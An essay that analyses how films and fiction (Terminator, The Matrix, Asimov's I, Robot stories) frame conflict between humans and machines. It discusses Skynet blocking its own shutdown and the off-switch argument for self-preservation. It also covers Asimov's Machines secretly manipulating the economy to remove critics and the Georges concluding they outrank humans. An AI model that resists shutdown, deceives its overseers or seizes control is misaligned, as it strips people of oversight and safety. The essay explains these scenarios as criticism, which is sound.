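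Sarah directs her anger at Miles Dyson, Cyberdyne's director of special projects. Filmsite records the line that he is "directly responsible" for Skynet, because he will invent the processor behind it. She goes to his house to shoot him, but can't do it. In Cameron's words she has "systematically dehumanized herself", and for one scene she behaves like a Terminator. When Dyson learns what his work will lead to, he helps destroy it, according to EBSCO's *Terminator 2*, and dies in the attempt.

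Brians calls this the hoariest cliché in bad science fiction, the crucial scientist whose removal saves the world. His counterexample is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union built a few years after the Americans did. The objection is a good one, and the T-800's story supports it. Dyson was working from a broken chip that his company had secretly salvaged from the first Terminator, and politicians and officers, not Dyson, decided to put the missiles under Skynet's control. The later films also support it. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the US military's software developers build Skynet anyway, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), where Skynet never comes to exist, an unrelated cyberwarfare system called Legion starts a war.

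### Hatred, self-defence or orders

The first two films give little evidence that the machines hate humans, though viewers can easily read hatred into the red eyes and the heaps of skulls. A Terminator that feels no pity or fear presumably feels no hatred either, and no character attributes hatred to Skynet. Skynet comes closest to voicing a grievance much later, in *Terminator Genisys* (2015), when it complains that mankind's talk of peace is insincere. If Skynet did hate humans for being human, the assumption of opposition would hold in its strongest form, because nothing people offered could end the war.

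Self-defence fits *Terminator 2* better. A few operators try to shut Skynet down, and it strikes back. On this reading, the opposition is real but depends on the situation, and calmer operators might have avoided it. However, Skynet kills three billion people, most of whom had never heard of it. That counts as self-defence only if Skynet treats every human as an accomplice of its operators. It must therefore already assume two camps, so self-defence can't explain where they came from. *Terminator 3* weakens this reading further, since Skynet itself causes the computer virus that leads the military to hand over control.

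The remaining possibility is that Skynet was doing its job. An article on robotics in The Conversation suggests that it may have reacted "exactly as it should have", given that its makers had set it up to defend against all attacks. If Skynet counted a shutdown as an attack on the defence network, it would have treated its operators as attackers. This fits Reese's line, because a machine told to look for threats on the other side also found them on its own side. The conflict then comes from an order that one group of frightened humans wrote with another group in mind, rather than from a quarrel between species. Skynet would still be misaligned, because its makers would have rejected what it did with the order.

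According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Terminator*, Cameron has said that Skynet did what it was programmed to do and then felt tremendous guilt. That is a fan site's paraphrase, and nothing in the first two films shows any guilt. The military reading also doesn't explain why Skynet tattoos survivors and works them to death, which no plausible defence order would call for. But it explains the first strike without assuming anything about how machines in general feel about people, and it requires the least invention of the three readings.

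### Changing sides in the sequels

From 2009 on, the series is full of characters who don't fit the division between soldiers of flesh and soldiers of metal.

| Character | Title | Body | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Wright | *Terminator Salvation* (2009) | Human heart and brain on a metal skeleton | Skynet's, without knowing it, then the resistance's |
| John Connor | *Terminator Genisys* (2015) | A human whom Skynet has converted into a machine | Skynet's |
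| "Pops" | *Terminator Genisys* | A Terminator | Sarah's, having raised her from childhood |
| Grace | *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) | A human soldier with machine enhancements | The resistance's |
| "Carl" | *Terminator: Dark Fate* | A Terminator | Skynet's, then Sarah's, at first in secret |
| Kokoro | *Terminator Zero* (2024) | An AI system | Undecided for much of the story |

Marcus is the hardest character to classify as human or machine. He was a death row prisoner who signed his body over to Cyberdyne, and he wakes after the war believing he is still an ordinary man. Skynet has planted a chip in him so that he will lead it to John Connor and the young Kyle Reese. John doesn't trust him, but they agree that Marcus will enter Skynet's base and find out where it is holding Reese (Mind Matters, 2025), even though Reese said in the 1984 film that nobody can bargain with a Terminator. Marcus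 tears out the chip when he discovers it, and at the end he gives John his heart. The humans in the film also disagree with each other. The resistance's commanders are ready to bomb the base with its prisoners inside, but John refuses.

In *Genisys*, John, the leader of the human side, works for Skynet. He travels back in time to make sure that Skynet comes into being, while Pops, a machine, fights him to protect Sarah. John has human ancestry but a machine body, so Sarah has to judge which side he is on by what he does.

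In *Dark Fate* a Terminator kills the teenage John in 1998 and then has no further orders, because the Skynet that sent it no longer exists. It takes the name Carl, lives with a woman and her son, and sells curtains. It develops something like a conscience and starts sending Sarah anonymous warnings of other Terminators' arrivals so that she can destroy them. Carl later helps Sarah and Grace destroy a machine sent by Legion, and both Carl and Grace die in the fight. The boundary between humans and machines is in a very different place from where it was in the first film, but the war has hardly changed. Most of these characters change sides, but the division between the sides remains.

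The television series go further and put machines on opposing sides. In *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009), a shape-shifting Terminator runs a technology company and develops an AI to oppose Skynet. In the animated *Terminator Zero*, set in Tokyo in 1997, the scientist Malcolm Lee has built an AI called Kokoro to compete with Skynet. He must decide whether to put it online before Skynet attacks, and he spends much of the series arguing with it over whether humanity deserves saving. He can't assume it will side with either him or the other machines.

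### Objections from AI researchers

In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions from the public on Reddit. A lecturer asked how to handle "the Terminator conversation", which students kept starting in classes on AI. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A highly capable AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if its goals differed from theirs. He compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

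This objection is strong if Skynet is motivated by hatred, but much weaker if Skynet is a defence system that followed its orders too well, which is very nearly an example of what Hawking worried about.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, first raised a different objection. In a 2016 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he was less worried about computers taking over the world than about people misusing AI, for instance in weapons or manipulative advertising. By 2023 he thought the danger was less remote than he had believed, and he has since warned that AI systems could escape human control. His later argument doesn't depend on machines hating people either. An AI could resist being switched off simply because staying on helps it achieve whatever goal it has.

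Others object to the details. *Apocalypse Delayed*, a 2026 textbook chapter by Curtin, quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who calls the ways in which films have AI kill people "completely ludicrous". Yue accepts that AI could cause a lot of harm, but expects it to happen in ways nothing like the films. He is surely right about most of what they show. An AI that can win a nuclear war in an afternoon would have little reason to send armed metal skeletons after the survivors, and would be unlikely to fight them for thirty years and lose. The AI also does not need a moment of self-awareness. A program can act on the fact that it has an off switch without being conscious, provided that its model of the world includes the switch.

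The scene with the plug survives these objections. Suppose a system's only goal is to intercept missiles, and it compares two plans. In one, it lets its operators switch it off and intercepts nothing afterwards. In the other, it blocks them and goes on intercepting. The second plan serves its goal better, even if the system doesn't fear death or resent its operators. Any goal that takes time to achieve would give the same result. The argument holds only if the system understands that shutdown is possible, has some way to prevent it, and has a goal that gives no weight to the operators' wish to stop it. Engineers can try to change each of these conditions.

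NPR science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel made a similar point in the discussion with Nadworny and colleagues about the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. He said nobody had told them to attack, but they had a task and this was how they went about it. He still didn't think the world was heading for the *Terminator* scenario "just yet".

The argument about the plug also doesn't fully explain why Skynet attacks humanity. It gives a system a reason to guard its off switch, and perhaps to make sure that nobody can try to use it again, but locking the operators out might be enough for that. When its operators panicked, Skynet already controlled thousands of nuclear missiles that people had deployed for use against other people.

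## The Matrix

In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won a war against humans. The year is about 2199, and almost everyone lies unconscious in a pod, experiencing a computer simulation of 1999 called the Matrix. Some free humans live in Zion, an underground city, and send crews into the simulation to wake others. Morpheus, the captain of one crew, wakes a programmer called Neo and tells him how the war began.

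In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus admits that his people have "only bits and pieces of information" about the war between humans and machines. He says that early in the twenty-first century, with all mankind united in celebration, humans created an AI, "a singular consciousness that spawned an entire race of machines". He doesn't know which side struck first, only that humans "scorched the sky" to cut the machines off from solar power and that the machines then found another source of energy in human bodies.

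In Morpheus's account, humans and machines are two races, each united, and he gives no cause for the war between them. Neo doesn't ask for one. By 1999, the uprising story was so familiar that a film could leave the cause out.

### Humans as a power source

Morpheus says that each person gives off upwards of 25,000 BTUs (British thermal units) of heat, and that the electricity in one body exceeds that of a 120-volt battery. The comparison with a battery means little, because volts don't measure energy. He gives no time period for the heat, but if he means per day, the figure is nearly three times what an ordinary adult gives off.

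The bigger problem is that a body releases only the energy it took in as food. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, and body temperature is so close to room temperature that even a perfect engine could turn only about five of those watts into electricity. The machines feed liquefied corpses to the living, but one corpse holds roughly two months' food for one adult, and no crops grow under the black sky. Burning the food would produce more electricity. Morpheus also says the machines combine human energy with "a form of fusion", which would presumably power their world without people.

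Fans often say that the Wachowskis first wanted the machines to use human brains as processors and that the studio thought this was too confusing. The story is unverified, though the processor idea would explain the pods better.

The power plant works much better as a plot device. Skynet has little use for people, but the machines in The Matrix have to keep their enemy alive and fairly content. Morpheus remarks on the irony that humans, who had always depended on machines to survive, now keep the machines running. Samuel Butler predicted a similar arrangement in 1863, in which a mechanical race would keep people as livestock, but he expected people to know about it.

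### Who counts as "us"

Morpheus divides humans from machines less neatly in practice than in the history he tells Neo. In a training program he leads Neo through a crowd of office workers and explains that these are the people the crew wants to save. But he says most of them aren't ready to leave the Matrix and many would fight to protect it, and he warns Neo that "if you are not one of us, you are one of them."

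Morpheus counts anyone still connected to the Matrix as one of "them" because the agents, programs that police the Matrix, can take over that person's body. "Them" therefore includes nearly every human being alive. When Neo and his crewmate Trinity go to rescue Morpheus, they shoot their way through a lobby full of human guards, whose real bodies also die in their pods. The freed humans have a slang word for people who are still connected, "coppertop", after a brand of battery.

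One of the crew, Cypher, defects to the machines. After nine years of cold and bad food, he betrays Morpheus to the agents in exchange for a new life inside the Matrix, where he will be rich and remember nothing. He kills several crewmates to get it. When Trinity protests that Morpheus set them free, Cypher answers that all he does is follow Morpheus's orders, and that he would rather have the Matrix.

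### Agent Smith's theory of humanity

Morpheus only hints at the idea of species in his history, but Agent Smith discusses it openly when he interrogates the captured Morpheus. Smith compares humans to the dinosaurs and says that the future belongs to the machines. He also says he had a revelation while trying to classify the human species. Mammals instinctively reach an equilibrium with their surroundings, he says, but humans multiply until they have consumed everything and then spread to another area, as a virus does. He calls humans "a plague" and his own kind "the cure."

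Mammals have no instinct for living in balance with their environment, contrary to Agent Smith's speech. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where nothing hunted them. Within twenty years there were about 6,000, they had eaten most of the lichen, and one hard winter killed all but a few dozen. When mammal populations stay in balance, it is because of hunger, disease and predators. Smith's speech, which calls humans a plague, is othering in the sense of treating a whole group as a threat without looking at its members, and human propagandists have used the same vocabulary before massacres. Morpheus also treats the agents as interchangeable, replying when Smith introduces himself, "You all look the same to me."

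Smith then sends the other agents out of the room and stops talking about evolution. He tells Morpheus that he hates the Matrix, that he can't stand the smell of humans, and that he wants the access codes to Zion because nobody will need him in the simulation once Zion is gone. *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, a commentary on the scene, describes him here as "a frustrated man". He was speaking for all machines a minute earlier, but his reasons for wanting the codes are personal, and he hides them from the other agents.

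### "The Second Renaissance"

Four years later, the Wachowskis filled in the missing history in *The Animatrix* (2003), an anthology of nine animated shorts. Two of the shorts make up "The Second Renaissance", which Mahiro Maeda directed. It is presented as a documentary from Zion's archives, with a narrator called the Instructor.

By the middle of the twenty-first century, humans have robots with real intelligence and use them for menial work, much as the owners do in *R.U.R.* One scene of robots at work looks to The Matrix 101's *The Animatrix*, a fan guide, exactly like slaves building the pyramids. Then a domestic robot called B1-66ER overhears his owner planning to scrap him. He kills the owner, the owner's dogs and a repairman. (The model number can be read as "Bigger", probably after Bigger Thomas, the young Black man who kills in Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*.)

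At his trial, B1-66ER says that he did not want to die. The prosecution answers that an owner may destroy his own property. In a companion comic, quoted by the fan site Matrix Resolutions, B1-66ER also testifies that he reviewed his entire performance record and was "unable to duplicate Mr. Krause's conclusion" that he should go.

After B1-66ER's trial, the state of New York orders the destruction of not only him but every robot of his type, as the film blog Unshaved Mouse (2022) recounts. Robots protest in the streets, humans protest beside them, and governments kill both. In the blog's reading, these scenes recall the Million Man March, Tiananmen Square and the Holocaust. In another scene, a mob beats a robot that looks like a woman while she cries out that she is real.

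The surviving robots leave for the Middle East and found their own country, Zero One. It makes better and cheaper goods than anyone else, and the human economies shrink. Human governments respond with an embargo and a naval blockade. Zero One sends ambassadors to apply for United Nations membership, with plans for what Matrix Wiki calls "a stable, civil relationship with humanity". The delegates refuse, and security guards seize the ambassadors.

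Human forces then bomb Zero One with nuclear weapons. Heat and radiation do the machines little harm, and they advance through one country after another. As a last resort, the generals launch Operation Dark Storm, which blocks out the sun. This fails too. The fighting gets worse, and the machines experiment on prisoners until they learn to draw power from a living body. The machines' representative returns to the United Nations, where the human leaders sign a surrender that hands over their people's bodies. The representative then blows up the building with everyone in it.

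If this history is accurate, humans struck first, which answers the question Morpheus left open. Swehla, in *No fate but what we make*, notes that film wars with machines often begin when people try to switch one off, and includes B1-66ER with HAL and Skynet. The attempt to switch off B1-66ER led to his crime, but it did not start the war. Between the trial and the bombing, Zero One had time to grow from a refuge into the world's leading economy, and different human decisions at several points could have changed the outcome. Before the trial, B1-66ER had no army and no cause beyond his own survival. The order to destroy robots by type gave every other robot the same enemy, and the embargo gave them a common interest as citizens of one country. In the first film, the machines seem to have been united from birth, but here governments impose that unity on them.

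Prejudice wasn't the only cause of the war, however. Zero One was ruining its competitors, and people who lose their livelihoods have a conflict of interest with whoever replaced them, even if both sides are civil. The ambassadors' plan may or may not have dealt with this conflict. The film gives no details, and the delegates didn't wait to hear them. The machines also chose to kill the human leaders after those leaders had signed a surrender, which gained Zero One nothing it didn't already have.

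Matrix Resolutions also argues that the narrator is a machine and the file is propaganda, because no human would describe people as strange mammals that keep multiplying, or call the enslavement of humanity a renaissance. TV Tropes' *YMMV / The Animatrix* records the same suspicion among viewers, but notes that she also acknowledges the machines' sins and closes with a blessing on "all forms of intelligence". A propagandist would probably have cut the experiments on prisoners. It is still odd that Zion's archives hold a full history of the war when Morpheus, one of its captains, doesn't know who started it, but the Wachowskis probably hadn't written that history when they wrote his dialogue.

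In "Matriculated", another short in the anthology, a group of humans capture hostile machines and put them in a small simulation of their own. They hope to win the machines over by kindness, so that a machine will help them because it wants to, whereas the reprogrammed Terminator was made to help. This works with one machine, which then fights for its captors. But when the woman it has grown attached to is dying, it does something terrible to her even though it is on her side. It connects her to the simulation without asking, so that they can stay together, and she screams when she sees where she is.

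### Divisions on both sides

The two 2003 sequels, *The Matrix Reloaded* and *The Matrix Revolutions*, show divisions among both the humans and the machines. In *Reloaded*, Councillor Hamann, one of Zion's elders, takes Neo down to the engineering level at night to look at the machines that clean the city's air and water. "These machines are keeping us alive while other machines are coming to kill us," he says. Neo objects that people control these machines and could shut them down. Hamann, who claims not to have a point, agrees that they could smash the machines to bits, but adds that they would then have to think about their lights, heat and air. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* saw the same dependence but wanted to destroy the machines anyway.

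Zion also depends on the machines. The Architect, the program that designed the Matrix, tells Neo that some people always reject the simulation, and that the machines let these people have a city to keep them from crashing the system. The machines destroy the city whenever it grows too large, and have done so five times already. Each time, 23 people chosen from the Matrix rebuild it. The Oracle, whose prophecy has guided the resistance from the beginning, is also a program.

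In *Revolutions*, Neo meets a family of programs in a railway station between the Matrix and the machine world. The parents, Rama-Kandra and Kamala, made their daughter, Sati, out of love. This Is Barry's *The Matrix Revolutions (2003)* explains that the machine world deletes programs that have no purpose. Sati has none, so her parents are smuggling her into the Matrix, where the Oracle will look after her. BreezeWiki's *Rama Kandra* notes that Neo is surprised to hear a program speak of love, which he had thought was a human emotion. Rama-Kandra replies that love is a word and that the connection it implies is what matters.

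The rule that threatens Sati is the one that B1-66ER's owner applied to him. The war began with a robot marked for scrap, and the machines that won it now scrap each other. Matrix Resolutions also makes this connection, and speculates that B1-66ER would have ended up among the exiles, the programs that hide in the Matrix to avoid deletion. But Rama-Kandra's love for his daughter doesn't make him an ally of humanity. He tells Neo that he manages recycling operations for the power plant, which probably means that he oversees the liquefying of the dead.

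*Matrix of the Mind* (van der Bijl, 2004) objects from a Christian point of view to the trilogy's likeness between people and programs. It argues that the films treat the mind as a complex organic machine, when humans have a spiritual nature that sets them apart. The films do depend on the mind being a kind of machine. Neo learns kung fu from a data file, and the plot wouldn't work if minds couldn't run on the same equipment as programs. The films assume this without arguing for it, and whether the mind really is a machine is a philosophical question.

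After Neo destroys him at the end of the first film, Smith returns free of the machines' control and able to copy himself over anyone he touches. He once called humanity a virus, but he is now the only character in the series who behaves like one. He overwrites humans and programs, including Sati and the Oracle. He also overwrites Bane, a member of a Zion crew who is visiting the Matrix, and enters the real world in Bane's body. Movie Quotes and More records his line that "without purpose, we would not exist", and his new purpose is to multiply until there is nothing left.

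Neo therefore goes to the machine city to negotiate. In theforekatz's summary, *Matrix Revolutions (2003)* (2018), he warns the machines' leader that Smith has taken the whole Matrix and will take the machine world next, and offers to stop Smith in return for peace. The leader shouts that machines need nothing, then accepts, and the army attacking Zion halts. The machines connect Neo to the Matrix, Smith copies himself over Neo, and the machines use Neo's body to destroy every copy of Smith at once.

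Under the truce, the Architect promises the Oracle that only people who want to leave the Matrix may go, while everyone else stays in the power plant. Movie Mistakes' *The Matrix Revolutions* notes his doubt that the peace will last. He keeps the agreement but still holds humans in contempt. When the Oracle asks whether he will keep his word, he replies, "What do you think I am? Human?"

*The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), which Lana Wachowski directed alone, takes place about sixty years later. The truce has unexpectedly led to a war among the machines, which ran short of power as people left the pods and fought over what remained. Some machines joined the humans. Bugs, a young captain, has three aboard her ship and tells Neo that they prefer the name "Synthients". According to WhatCulture's *The Matrix Resurrections*, she says that Neo's journey to the machine city eroded the idea of sides.

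Humans and Synthients have built a new city, Io, where they grow real strawberries. Io's leader says Zion's mistake was to think that it had to be one side or the other. In *All We Ever Were, Just Zeroes and Ones* (Sorg and Pearce, 2022), a conversation between two reviewers, Josh Pearce says he would rather have spent more time in Io than in the Matrix. He calls the friendly machines "reprogrammed". Bugs treats them as allies who changed their minds, and the difference matters because a reprogrammed machine hasn't agreed to anything.

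### Technology as the rescuer

Some scholars doubt that all this amounts to a humane correction of the first film. Van der Laan (2016) argues in *Movies, Machines, and Human Beings* that the Terminator films and the Matrix trilogy only appear to defend humanity against technology. Machines seem to embody evil and have to be conquered, yet in "a strange reversal" technology "proves to be our salvation". He also argues that the films present humanity's total surrender to technology, and absorption into it, as inevitable.

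The scenes support his account of the rescue. Zion's crews fight the machines by plugging themselves into a computer. They travel in hovercraft, upload their combat training and take advice from a program. Neo can defeat agents because he can read and alter code. At the climax of the trilogy, he saves both species by letting machines connect him to the Matrix. The Wachowskis named the machines' leader Deus Ex Machina, "the god from the machine", so they almost certainly knew that the rescue depended on a machine. The crews' one effective weapon against machines is also technology, an electromagnetic pulse that disables every electrical system nearby. When a ship fires one inside Zion in *Revolutions*, it stops the attackers but also disables the city's own defences.

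But the rescue depends on decisions by both a human and a machine, not on technology alone. The machines' leader has no plan for dealing with Smith until Neo brings one, and the bargain works because Neo is willing to die for it. Neo can make the offer only because, in *Reloaded*, he rejects the choice the Architect had prepared for him, which was to let Zion fall and help restart the system.

The claim about total surrender fits the trilogy less well. Neo asks for peace rather than offering submission, and he wins people the right to leave the Matrix. Zion survives outside it. The best evidence for absorption is that the machines carry Neo's body away at the end, and *Resurrections* strengthens it. In that film, the machines have repaired him and Trinity and put them back into pods, where a program called the Analyst has discovered that their longing for each other generates more power.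 This closely matches Van der Laan's argument, though he was writing five years before the film came out. But the plot is about Neo and Trinity escaping, with help from humans and Synthients.

His "strange reversal", in which machines save people from machines, is also strange only to someone who already believes that all machines belong to one camp. Hamann saw nothing odd in it, since the air pumps and the killing machines had never been on the same side.

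In *Forget the Red Pill*, Niessen (2022) objects to *Resurrections* on political grounds. He argues that the film's longing for synergy between humans and machines sounds too much like the transhumanist fantasy that drives Big Tech, in which people use technology to outgrow human limits while the industry burns out people and the planet. This is a better objection than the one about surrender because it addresses who would benefit from the friendship. There are no companies in Io. A technology firm that tells its customers to stop thinking in terms of humans against machines may be sincere, but it also has something to sell them.

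### The four assumptions after four films

Of the four assumptions, the films best support the idea that humans and machines differ in kind, though only in a weakened form. Programs begin with a purpose and can be copied or deleted, unlike Tank, the crewman who boasts of being "one hundred percent pure, old fashioned, home-grown human". But programs can also love and fear death, and Smith can live in a man's body, so whether a character is a human or a program is a poor guide to how they will behave.

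The division between humans and machines is already unclear in *The Matrix* (1999), where Morpheus counts most of humanity among the enemy. The machines stay united slightly longer. In "The Second Renaissance" they fight as one nation, after human governments have given them ample reason to, but there are refugees among them by *Revolutions*, and they have fought a civil war by *Resurrections*.

The assumption that humans and machines are opposed is harder to dismiss. Neo's truce refutes the strong version, in which one side must destroy the other, since both survive and even cooperate against Smith. But the conflict over the power plant remains despite the goodwill on Io, and most of the human race is still asleep in the plant when the fourth film ends. The Analyst needs people in pods, and they have an interest in getting out. There are now humans and machines on both sides of this conflict,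 because the Synthients want to help people leave and many of the sleepers, like Cypher, would prefer to stay.

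## I, Robot, in Asimov's stories and in the 2004 film

Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science-fiction writer, wrote about robots partly because the uprising story bored him. In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), which the University of Michigan quotes, he recalls tiring of 1930s science fiction's "dull hundred-times-told tale" in which people made robots and the robots destroyed them. According to an Aberystwyth University page on technophobia, he called the fear behind this story the "Frankenstein complex", meaning "the unreasoning human fear of robots".

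Asimov thought of a robot as one more manufactured object. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so he expected a sensible company to build safeguards into its robots too.

The name "Frankenstein complex" is a little unfair to Mary Shelley. In her 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature as soon as it comes to life, and it turns violent only after he and everyone else it meets have rejected it. The creature that is evil from the start comes from the films. Shelley faults Victor for giving no thought to what would happen after he made the creature, which is close to Asimov's own view.

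### The Three Laws

Asimov's safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human beings, unless an order would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov credited the Three Laws of Robotics to his editor, John W. Campbell, who replied that he had only found them in Asimov's stories. EBSCO follows Campbell's version. All three laws first appeared together in "Runaround" in 1942.

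The order of Asimov's Three Laws rules out the revolts in the stories discussed earlier. If the Laws had bound B1-66ER in "The Second Renaissance", he would have had to let his owner scrap him, because a robot's own survival comes last.

The wording of the Three Laws matters as much as their order. In "Little Lost Robot", people work near radiation that is safe for them in small doses but ruins robots, and the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues. The company therefore deletes the First Law's clause against standing by while a human comes to harm. Susan Calvin, Asimov's recurring robopsychologist, thinks this is a terrible idea because a robot could now drop a heavy weight over a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

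*Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*, an article on the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, quotes Asimov as saying he had convinced himself that his Laws of Robotics were "necessary and sufficient for human safety", but his plots give less reason for confidence. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke's two-part 1990s paper for computer professionals, describes the Laws as mainly a literary device whose ambiguities supplied the conflicts for many stories.

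The most serious gap in the Laws is that they don't define "human being". A robot must decide who is human before it can apply the First Law, and if it decides wrongly, it can kill people without breaking any of the Laws.

### A test for humanity in "Evidence"

*I, Robot* (1950) collects nine of Asimov's robot stories. In one of them, "Evidence", people try to find out whether a man is a robot by checking whether he obeys the Laws of Robotics.

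Stephen Byerley is a district attorney running for mayor. His opponent, Francis Quinn, claims that Byerley must be a robot because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Calvin hands Byerley an apple and he eats it, but she says this proves nothing, since anyone who could build such a good imitation would have made it able to eat. An X-ray would settle the question, but Byerley refuses one as an invasion of his privacy, and he wears a shield that spoils the image when an official secretly X-rays him. The official's search warrant also describes the house as Byerley's. A robot can't own property, so the court has accidentally recognised him as human.

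Calvin explains that if Byerley breaks one of the Three Laws, he is human, but if he keeps all three, he may be a robot or "may simply be a very good man", because the Laws resemble the principles of most ethical systems. A decent person protects others, defers to proper authority and looks after himself when neither duty gets in the way. Googe (2017) similarly reads the Laws as a practical ethics of behaviour for both humans and robots. The Laws can therefore distinguish a human from a robot only when the human breaks one.

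At a rally before a hostile crowd, a heckler dares Byerley to hit him. Byerley knocks him down, Calvin announces that Byerley is human, and he wins the election. Before he takes office, Calvin visits him and mentions that a robot may strike a human in one case, when the human "is merely another robot". An old teacher who lives with Byerley, and who may have built him, had been away in the country for months before the rally and could have built a robot heckler there.

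The crowd's test for telling robots from humans worked only if they already knew that the heckler Byerley hit was human, and nobody had checked. Byerley later has his body atomised, and Calvin, who believes he was a robot, admits there is no way to find out. She doesn't think it matters, because he was a very good mayor.

### Solaria's accent rule

In "Evidence" the uncertainty about who is human is harmless, or even useful, because the character who may be a robot is kind to everybody. Asimov used the same uncertainty for a darker purpose in *Robots and Empire* (1985). A captain named D.G. Baley lands on Solaria, a rich planet whose inhabitants have disappeared and left millions of robots behind. With him are Gladia, who was born there, and a robot called Daneel. They meet Landaree, an overseer robot built to look like a woman. The Fandom wiki page *R. Landaree* explains that she counts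 only people with a genuine Solarian accent as human. She accepts Gladia, but attacks Baley and Daneel with a whip and a blaster.

Landaree still has the First Law, which forbids harming humans, but her makers have reduced the number of people it covers. An army could narrow any rule that protects "humans" or "civilians" in the same way, and its soldiers, human or mechanical, could still believe they had never broken it. Testing people by their accent is also a very old practice. In the Book of Judges, the men of Gilead ask fugitives to say "shibboleth" and kill those who pronounce it "sibboleth".

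Baley sees that the rule also endangers the Solarians who made it. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire*, a Solarian who briefly lost the accent might be attacked by his own robots. Baley and his companions take this as evidence that the Solarians really have gone.

In Asimov's earlier novel *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn*, a villain convinces his robot, without any special programming, that a short man from another planet isn't human. The robot believes him because the villain's people have bred themselves to be tall and alike.

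### George Nine and George Ten

In "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), U.S. Robots, the company that employs Susan Calvin, wants to sell its robots on Earth, where anyone might give them orders, including children and criminals. The company builds a series of robots, nicknamed George, that will learn to judge whose orders they should obey. George Ten asks to discuss the problem with his predecessor, George Nine.

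They first advise the company to get the public used to robots by making simple mechanical birds and insects, whose work is so limited that they won't need the Three Laws. The company takes the advice and puts both Georges in storage. There, in the brief moments when they have enough power to talk, they finish their original task. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A robot should prefer the orders of an educated, principled and rational person to those of an ignorant or irrational one.
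2. Superficial physical features, such as skin colour or disability, have no bearing on who should be obeyed.
3. The Georges are among the most rational and principled thinkers on Earth, and differ from other people only physically.
4. Therefore they are human beings in the sense that matters, and their orders and safety come before everyone else's.

The first two steps are reasonable principles, and the second would have stopped Solaria's overseer. The mistake comes between the third and the fourth. The company asked the Georges whom to obey, and they used the answer to decide whom to protect. A surgeon's opinion on an operation should count for more than a toddler's, but that doesn't give the surgeon a greater right to live. Defining humans by descent could fix this, but then Andrew Martin, the hero of Asimov's next major robot story, could never qualify as human.

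The Georges therefore draw the distinction by ability. This still divides humans from machines, because the Georges end up on one side and nearly everyone else on the other. They wait in storage until the day they take over. Asimov had set out to write against the idea of a machine uprising, but in this story his own safeguards lead to one.

### "The Bicentennial Man"

In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), the household robot Andrew Martin also wants to be human, but he wants other people to recognize him as human. He has an unexpected talent for carving wood. He earns money, buys his freedom, and gradually replaces his metal body with an organic one, designing artificial organs that human patients also use.

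Andrew's freedom does not protect him. Two men who meet him on a road order him to undress and talk about taking him apart, and the Second Law would oblige him to let them. Under the Laws, this would be damage to a machine, and the Third Law's requirement that a robot protect itself gives way to any firm order. If Andrew were human, the same act would be murder and every robot nearby would have to stop it. The passage also counts against the Laws as ethics, whatever their value as safeguards, because no decent morality would require someone with Andrew's mind to help two bullies destroy him.

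The last obstacle to Andrew's recognition as a human is his brain, which doesn't age. He decides to have a robot surgeon alter it so that he will die. The surgeon refuses to do harm, but Andrew gets the operation by replying that the rule applies only to humans and that he is a robot too. The world's government declares him a man on his two hundredth birthday, as he is dying.

Asimov regarded "The Bicentennial Man" and "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" as opposite futures. In both, robots come to count as human. Andrew asks humans to accept him as one of them, while the Georges decide for themselves that they are human and rank everyone else below them. Neither story offers a definition of "human" that an engineer could build into a robot. A strict definition based on birth would leave Andrew unprotected from bullies, and one based on reason would let the Georges dominate everyone else.

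In the 1990s the novelist Roger MacBride Allen, who had discussed the idea with Asimov, tried changing the Laws instead. His robots must cooperate with humans but need not obey them, and nobody can order them to destroy themselves. These changes would have helped Andrew without anyone having to decide whether he was human.

### "The Evitable Conflict" and the Zeroth Law

The last story in *I, Robot* is set in 2052. Byerley has become World Co-ordinator, and vast computers called the Machines, which follow the First Law, direct the economy. War, famine and unemployment have ended. Then small things start going wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a mercury mine in Spain misses its targets.

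Byerley gives Calvin a history lesson that bears on the assumption that humans and machines are opponents. For centuries, he says, people believed that Europe had to be either Habsburg or French, and then either Catholic or Protestant, because it obviously could not remain half and half. They fought "inevitable" wars over each question, but no war settled it. Then circumstances changed, the question lost its importance, and Europe stayed half and half. His account is too kind to history, since millions of people died before that happened, but he is right that two camps can be sure one of them must win and both be wrong.

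Byerley suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful businessmen who resent taking instructions from computers, is sabotaging the Machines by ignoring their advice in order to discredit them. He wants to ban the Society. Calvin answers that this can't work, because the Machines record how much each executive tends to depart from their advice and adjust the next piece of advice so that his disobedience produces the result the Machines intended.

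Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing the errors themselves. Because they work for everyone at once, they have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole. The greatest harm to humanity would be economic collapse, and the most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines, so they must protect themselves first for humanity's sake. The errors in steel and mercury production are just large enough to remove members of the Society from important posts. One man, for example, loses his factory but gets another job.

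The Machines take over without a revolt or a grudge. Nobody dies, and the people they remove from power are only slightly worse off. The Machines keep their reasons secret because the truth might hurt people's pride, which would be a harm. Byerley, who is probably a robot, finds this rule by machines horrible, while Calvin, a human, finds it wonderful.

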